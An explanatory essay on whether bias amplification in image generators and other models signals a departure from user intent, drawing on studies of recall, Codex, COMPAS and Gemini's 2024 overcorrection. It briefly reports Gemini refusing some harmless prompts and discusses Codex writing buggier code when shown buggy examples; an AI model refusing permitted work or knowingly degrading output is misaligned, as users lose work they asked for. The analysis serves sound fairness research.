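Extended reasoning seems to help overall, but it can also lead a model to solve the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of the Fibonacci rabbit problem in which the rabbits are permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning answered that the population stays constant. A reasoning model treated that answer as too trivial, reinterpreted the rabbits as temporarily infertile, and gave the usual growth pattern.

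Some altered puzzles have more than one valid answer, so a correct response can look like a failure. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, reworded a puzzle whenever a model found an unintended but logical solution. The 11 models they tested still did much worse on 149 altered versions than on the 25 originals. Recall is harder to detect in puzzles with only two possible answers. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that several models answered "switch" to a version of the Monty Hall problem in which switching is wrong. The only wrong answer to that version is also the famous answer to the original, so the match alone is not evidence of recall.

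Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely failed, scoring 91% across the original and altered riddles, and its score dropped the least of the nine models between the two sets. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the models with larger drops. Fascendini and colleagues tested all nine without extended reasoning, and newer models have since replaced several of them, so the 50.7% average probably understates what current systems can do.

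### Counting parts in altered pictures

The same design works for models that answer questions about pictures. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on images such as a three-legged chicken and an Adidas-style logo with four stripes. The models answered every question about unaltered images correctly, but their average accuracy on altered ones was 17.05%. On the altered images, 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar version, which accounts for about nine in ten of the errors.

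The perfect score on unaltered images doesn't show that the models can count, because they could have answered from training data that chickens have two legs. Removing the background raised accuracy on altered images by 21 points, so the background contributed to the errors. The models also made mistakes on grids of shapes that the researchers had invented, where they tended to report the pattern of the neighbouring squares instead of the odd one out. A default answer can therefore come from the image itself as well as from training.

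These figures describe 2025 models and shouldn't be taken as current failure rates. *CounterCount*, a 2026 follow-up, uses pictures in which the number of parts such as ears or wheels differs from the usual number, so researchers still treat the problem as open. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) finds that examples in the prompt can reduce the errors, so at least some errors don't reflect a fixed inability to see the altered part.

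Errors of this kind can also distort tests of image generators, because vision models often label the images. Güzelant and colleagues had several systems read the same 960 clocks from their improved model, all with requested minutes that weren't multiples of five. A specialised clock reader scored 77.6% as correct, but GPT-5.6 scored only 50.7% as correct. On quarter-hour times the two were much closer, at 77.7% and 71.8%. GPT-5.6 may have rounded to more common times or may have been imprecise, and either would make a generator look worse on unusual requests than it is. A paired test therefore needs hand-labelled images from both the common and the unusual requests.

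## Deciding whether amplification shows a departure from the user's intent

A user who asks for ten pictures of an engineer and gets ten men may be pleased, annoyed or indifferent. Amplification depends only on the output and the training data, so it is the same in all three cases. It would still be very useful if it reliably indicated a departure from what the user wanted, because the share of women in a set of pictures is much easier to measure than intent.

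### The case for amplification as a warning sign

The strongest form of the argument is that a generator can legitimately base a picture on only two things, the prompt and, for details the prompt doesn't specify, the training examples that match it. If the output is more skewed than both can justify, the model has added skew that nobody asked for. A researcher can measure this added skew without first deciding how many engineers ought to be women. The method also works for any attribute that a classifier can label, so a program could check thousands of attributes and report departures that no one had thought to look for.

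Wang and Russakovsky argue that the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Wrongly labelling women as cooking carries a worse connotation than wrongly labelling men as cooking, because it repeats a historical stereotype. They also argue that we can often use patterns in the training data to identify the more harmful errors.

A definition from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its programming model Codex, helps to locate the weak point. Under that definition, a model is misaligned with a user's intent if it meets three conditions:

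- It produces B when the user would prefer A.
- It could have produced A.
- It could have distinguished situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

The proposal uses the training data as a proxy for the user's preference. This works only if the data are a fair guide to what people want when their prompts don't specify it. For some attributes they are, since nearly everyone who asks for a dog expects four legs and nearly every photographed dog has them. But people put photographs on the web for many reasons, and we have no general reason to expect an attribute to appear in those photographs as often as users of an image generator want it.

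The ability to find unexpected departures is also limited, because someone still has to choose the attributes or train a program to propose them. If a researcher tests 1,000 attributes with a 5% false-positive rate, about 50 will look amplified even if the model amplifies none of them.

### Dividing the gap from intent

Suppose the user wants an even split of men and women, and 90% of the generated engineers are men. The log-odds of a man are 2.20 in the output and 0 in the intended distribution. Bringing in the baseline divides that gap into two parts, all on the log-odds scale:

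output − intended = (output − baseline) + (baseline − intended)

The gap between a generator's output and what the user wanted has two parts. The first is amplification, the gap between the output and the training data. The second is the gap between the training data and what the user wanted. When the user wants an even split, this second part is the skew inherited from the data.

The table applies this to some invented cases. In the last row, the attribute is being white rather than being a man.

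| Case | Intended | Baseline | Output | Amplification | Inherited | Gap from intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers brochure, matched baseline | 50% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Careers brochure, loose baseline | 50% | 75% | 90% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| History of bridge-building | 90% | 75% | 90% | 1.10 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Careers brochure after a successful correction | 50% | 90% | 50% | −2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |
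| German soldiers of 1943 after the same kind of correction | 99% | 99% | 60% | −4.19 | 0 | −4.19 |

The first two rows use the two baselines from the engineer example. Changing the baseline moves half of the gap from one column to another but doesn't change the pictures the user gets.

When Seshadri and colleagues matched training captions to prompts, most of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion disappeared. This correction improved the estimate of what the model had added, but it didn't change the images, so any objection to them still applied. They also note that merely preserving the bias in the data may be undesirable.

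The table shows that amplification is neither necessary nor sufficient for a departure from the user's intent. In the first row, the output is far from what the user wanted even though amplification is zero. The third row has substantial amplification, but the user gets exactly the intended share. Amplification could still usually accompany a departure, depending on how common mismatched cases like these are.

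### Amplification that users would welcome

If 70% of the training programs for a task are correct and 95% of the model's programs are, the model has enlarged the majority. This is amplification by the definition used here, but hardly any user would complain. Much the same is true of sharp photographs, correct spelling and hands with five fingers. Developers work hard to make models better than their data in these respects, and a scan across thousands of attributes would flag each improvement as amplification.

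With pictures of people, too, a typical image may be exactly what the user wanted. *POET* (2025) describes a tool that automatically widens the range of images a prompt produces. Participants' preferences about diversity varied considerably. Some wrote stereotypes into their own prompts to suit more common audiences, even though the tool offered them a wider range. One can object to that choice, but a model that followed it would not have departed from the user's intent.

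### Faithful copies that users would reject

Codex is the opposite case. Researchers gave it 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. When the examples contained subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors, its solutions were worse than when the examples were correct. The difference grew with model size, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

The researchers explain that Codex is better described as predicting how the prompt would continue in its training data than as trying to help. They also doubted that the buggy examples were unfamiliar enough to confuse the model much, because its training data contain plenty of poor code. If they are right, measuring Codex against a baseline of files with similar bugs would show little or no amplification. They didn't measure such a baseline, so Codex may have added some bugs of its own. The proposal has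 a problem either way, because the more closely a researcher matches the baseline to a buggy prompt, the more bugs the baseline will contain, while the user still wants a program that works.

A model can show almost no amplification and still have very different error rates for different groups. Wang and Russakovsky found this in COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, when they compared its predictions for two racial groups at a range of thresholds for "high risk". Amplification was close to zero at almost every threshold, but at every realistic threshold the groups had very different false-positive rates (the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had classed as high risk).

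A made-up example shows how both can be true. Each group has 100 people, and the tool flags as many people in each group as go on to reoffend. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, since 60% of the people flagged in each group reoffend.

| | Reoffend | Flagged | Flagged but don't reoffend | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 of 50, or 40% |
| Group 2 | 30 | 30 | 12 | 12 of 70, or 17% |

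In both groups, the share of people flagged equals the share who reoffend, so amplification is zero. Yet among people who would never reoffend, those in group 1 are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group 2. Amplification compares totals, which can match even when the tool flags the wrong people.

The data are a poor target here for other reasons too. Wang and Russakovsky point out that the labels come from arrest records, which reflect whom the police arrested as well as who committed crimes. Risk can also change if someone intervenes. They even say that one might call a model with no amplification necessarily unfair in this setting, because it perpetuates past bias.

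COMPAS isn't a generator, and what its users intend is open to dispute. A court might care most that a flag indicates the same chance of reoffending for everyone, which it does in the example. But if the court wanted people who would not reoffend to face equal risks of being flagged, the tool would not meet that goal, and an amplification score would not reveal this.

### Corrections that overshoot

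In February 2024, Google paused the generation of images of people in its Gemini app. The app had produced racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and Vikings, as well as female popes, according to *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025). Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because it assumed that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may want to see one. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

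The assumption about football players is reasonable. The error was to treat an attribute as unspecified when the prompt had determined it. A request for a German soldier of 1943 doesn't mention race, but it plainly implies one in nearly every case, so race is part of the requested content.

A test for amplification would have scored this failure as an improvement. In the table above, the successful correction and the overshoot both have negative amplification, and the overshoot's is more negative. A test that flagged any large change from the baseline would flag the soldiers, but also the improved careers brochure. Telling the two cases apart requires some knowledge of what each prompt calls for, in addition to the direction and size of the change.

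The same question can arise with language models. Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training increased the share of women among OLMo 3's characters, but whether that was an overshoot depends on what the people asking for stories wanted.

Gemini also refused some harmless prompts. Measuring amplification can't detect this fault, because a refusal has no share of women to compare. The same is true of a hand with six fingers, a missing bicycle or a clock the model can't draw at any time of day. Measuring amplification also can't detect differences between groups that the model invents, since there is no real difference to enlarge. When a model reverts to a common pattern despite an explicit request, the prompt alone is enough to show the error.

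### What a user wants when the prompt doesn't say

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, point out that any description of reasonable length omits most of what a picture has to show, including the light, the viewpoint and what counts as breakfast. They expect a model to fill in such details using correlations in its training data, and they propose two alternatives.

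In the approach Hutchinson and colleagues call "ambiguity in, ambiguity out", the image is treated as a model of the user's intent, so it should be as vague as the prompt. For "a boss", the generator might draw a stick figure or someone facing away. In "ambiguity in, diversity out", the generator returns a set of images covering the possible readings, so the user would see many different bosses. Hutchinson and colleagues think the second approach is usually more practical, though someone has to decide which possibilities belong in the set.

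Neither approach aims to match the training data. If women make up 25% of the matching images and a generator draws four engineers independently at that rate, there is a 32% chance that all four are men. At 10%, the chance is 66%. A generator that reproduced its data exactly could still often fail to show the user that there was a choice.

Amplification may not matter to a single user. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe in *What Prompts Don't Say* that people with one-off requests generally count a prompt as successful if it eventually yields one satisfactory answer. Developers who build a product on a prompt need it to work across many situations.

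Even with one-off requests, the best share depends on whether users try again. Suppose 25% of the people who type "an engineer" want a woman and 75% want a man, but none of them specifies this in the prompt. Each person keeps generating until they get the picture they want.

| Women in the output | Users satisfied by the first image | Average number of images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | No limit, since a quarter never succeed |
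| 10% | 70% | 3.3 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 2.0 |
| 37% | 57% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 |

If only the first image counts, the generator should always draw a man. If users keep trying, the average wait is shortest when about 37% of the images show women, which is more balanced than what users want. So even if the training data matched demand exactly, amplification that cut the share of women from 25% to 10% would please more people at the first attempt but make the average user wait longer. Only users who want a woman would wait longer, needing ten images on average instead of four.

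Stable Diffusion can draw female engineers on request, so it meets the capability condition in the Codex paper's definition of misalignment. But when two people type the same prompt and want different images, no model can tell from the prompt what each wants. The default therefore doesn't meet the definition's conditions for misalignment with either person, however skewed it is. Considering each user's intent separately doesn't capture the problem. The paper offers these conditions as sufficient, so failing them doesn't establish that a model is aligned.

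The rest of the problem concerns the pattern across users. In experiments reported in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), people looked at six generated images and then answered a question such as what percentage of an occupation's US workforce is male. Those who had seen a deliberately inclusive set gave less biased answers than people who had seen no images. The questions came straight after the pictures, so the lasting effect could be smaller. But if pictures can shift beliefs about a group, the overall mix of generated images matters even to people who never wrote a prompt. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* similarly argues that default images can shape who seems normal.

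This is a good reason to measure defaults, but it is separate from whether the outputs match what users intended. Even if every user were content with a picture of a male engineer, the millions of resulting pictures could still give the public a false idea of who does the job.

### What people say they want

Studies of stated preferences don't support using training proportions as a stand-in for intent, though they don't offer a simple replacement either.

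Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including trip advice and product descriptions, and tested how often language models met them when the prompt didn't state them. In 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format but 22.9% for those that apply only in some situations, such as warning about the weather.

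Any score based on overall shares can miss failures to meet a conditional requirement. Suppose half of a travel assistant's customers need a visa and it mentions visas in half of its answers. If it chooses those answers at random, the overall share is exactly right, but half of the customers get the wrong advice. COMPAS has the same problem in a more serious setting.

The requirements in that study came largely from language models, and the researchers kept any that at least one of three annotators considered important, so they are reasonable guesses about what users want rather than records of it. Asking people directly also has limits. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses English-speaking crowdworkers' spontaneous answers, warns that people may leave out features they take for granted. A user who never mentions variety may be indifferent to it, or may be so used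 to it that they don't think to mention it.

Members of the groups depicted can also judge the images. In *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), a study with 133 respondents, people commented on, among other things, whether they felt represented in Stable Diffusion's images and whether features kept repeating. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) presents an automatic scorer for each of three disability communities, two in Kenya and one in the United States. Each community first assembled 400 photographs showing how it wished to be seen. A designated leader then rated generated images from 1 to 5, with a goal of about 300 ratings, and the researchers trained a model to predict the ratings. Its predictions agreed with the leaders' ratings significantly better than standard image scores did.

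The mix of images these communities want can differ from the mix of existing photographs. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments wants to see blind students in education and careers, partly to counter the belief that educating them is pointless. If few such photographs exist, a generator that matched its training data would rarely produce the images the organisation wants.

A weakness of the method is that a single person speaks for each community, though only after consulting its members. The scorer for a community that supplied fewer ratings was also unreliable. The researchers removed the most offensive images before anyone rated them, so the scorers may not recognise such images. A community's wishes can also conflict with those of the person typing the prompt, and someone then has to decide whose intent counts.

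### Measuring intent more directly

The simplest alternative is to ask users what they want. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lists what might appear in a picture, with a probability and an importance score for each item. It asks the user about items that are both uncertain and important. For a breakfast on a wooden table, it would ask about the cuisine before the type of wood. Users can also edit the list.

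In automatic tests, a simulated user answered the questions based on a particular target image. Within five turns, the system's images scored at least twice as high on a measure of fit as images made from the original short prompt. In a study with people, participants preferred the system's images in more than 80% of 550 cases. Some gain was almost inevitable, because the system had more information about the target. The test also assumes that the user already knows what the picture should look like. A user with no view may find a question about the engineer's gender a nuisance, and the answer doesn't settle what the default should be. The language model that chooses the questions may also share the generator's assumptions and so choose no questions about them.

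Someone who wants a set of pictures can state a target distribution. In *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025), participants were more satisfied with the variety of their images when they could specify and check it than when they used prompts alone. A stated target also lets a researcher measure the gap between output and intent without the training data, by subtracting the target distribution from the output distribution.

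However, a target covers only the attributes it names. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (2023) gives the example of a user preparing a presentation about children in science. The first five images all resembled boys. Asking for equal proportions improved the gender balance, producing two girls, two boys and one child of unclear gender, but it also turned one of the children into an older woman.

When the user sets no target, the developer has to choose one. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) leaves open whether the target should be an even split or match the actual statistics, and who should decide. The Gemini episode also raises the question of which prompts the target should apply to.

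Friedrich and colleagues built a benchmark around that last question, with 20 prompts that leave gender and race open, such as "farmer", 20 that determine gender, such as "pope", and 20 that determine race, such as "samurai". Precision falls when a generator adds groups that don't belong, and recall falls when it omits groups that do. Most generators had high precision, but their recall varied widely. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall but lower precision than the others, a milder form of the Gemini pattern.

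They then tried to improve Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adding gender and race terms at random increased variety but also changed prompts like "pope". Having a language model decide which attributes were open and then write suitable ones into the prompt gave the best precision and recall. This is encouraging, but the benchmark is small and its labels include judgements that others might reject, such as that "Olympic medal winner" settles race. Both scores also seem to measure which groups are present but not how often they appear, so a generator might score well on recall while producing only a few women.

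Paired prompts avoid some of these judgements by stating the intent in the prompt. A researcher can ask for an engineer, a female engineer and a male engineer. If the model fails either explicit request, it has clearly departed from the user's intent. If it succeeds at both, its default for "an engineer" doesn't come from an inability to draw the alternatives, but the test can't establish what that default should be.

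An audit of a finished product shouldn't rely on amplification alone.

 

### Amplification as a screening test

Amplification is most informative when the goal is to match the data. Wang and Russakovsky suggest the example of detecting automated accounts on social media, where the true labels are known and the concern is that a detector will be biased against names from certain regions. For a generator, the nearest equivalent is a user's request for a representative sample of some collection, such as synthetic records that keep the proportions of the originals.

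In other cases, measuring amplification can help decide where to look first. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* compared generated images with labour statistics for 75 professions. The two were closely related (a correlation of 0.87), but stereotypically male professions had 11.94 percentage points more men in the images than in the workforce, while stereotypically female ones showed no significant difference. This is a reason to check the stereotypically male professions first, though it doesn't establish that the images depart from what any user wanted. Gupta and Brown had 100 images for each combination of occupation and model, and were suitably cautious in treating the 16 of 80 results closest to an even split as only indicative.

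Screening is also useful when a developer replaces one model with another. Yang and colleagues found that the success rate for unstated requirements fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of comparisons between model versions, almost twice as often as for stated ones. Such changes are easy to miss when reading only a few outputs. The screen can use the old model's output as the baseline, and it should flag changes in both directions so that it catches overshoots.

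Someone then has to judge whether the flagged attributes, and a sample of the unflagged ones, match what users want. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attributes depart from intent, and the screen flags 60 of those along with 90 of the other 900. Reviewing all 150 flagged attributes would reveal the 90 false alarms but none of the 40 departures the screen missed. Many of the missed departures would probably come from skew inherited from the training data, because an amplification screen doesn't flag skew that the model reproduces without increasing.
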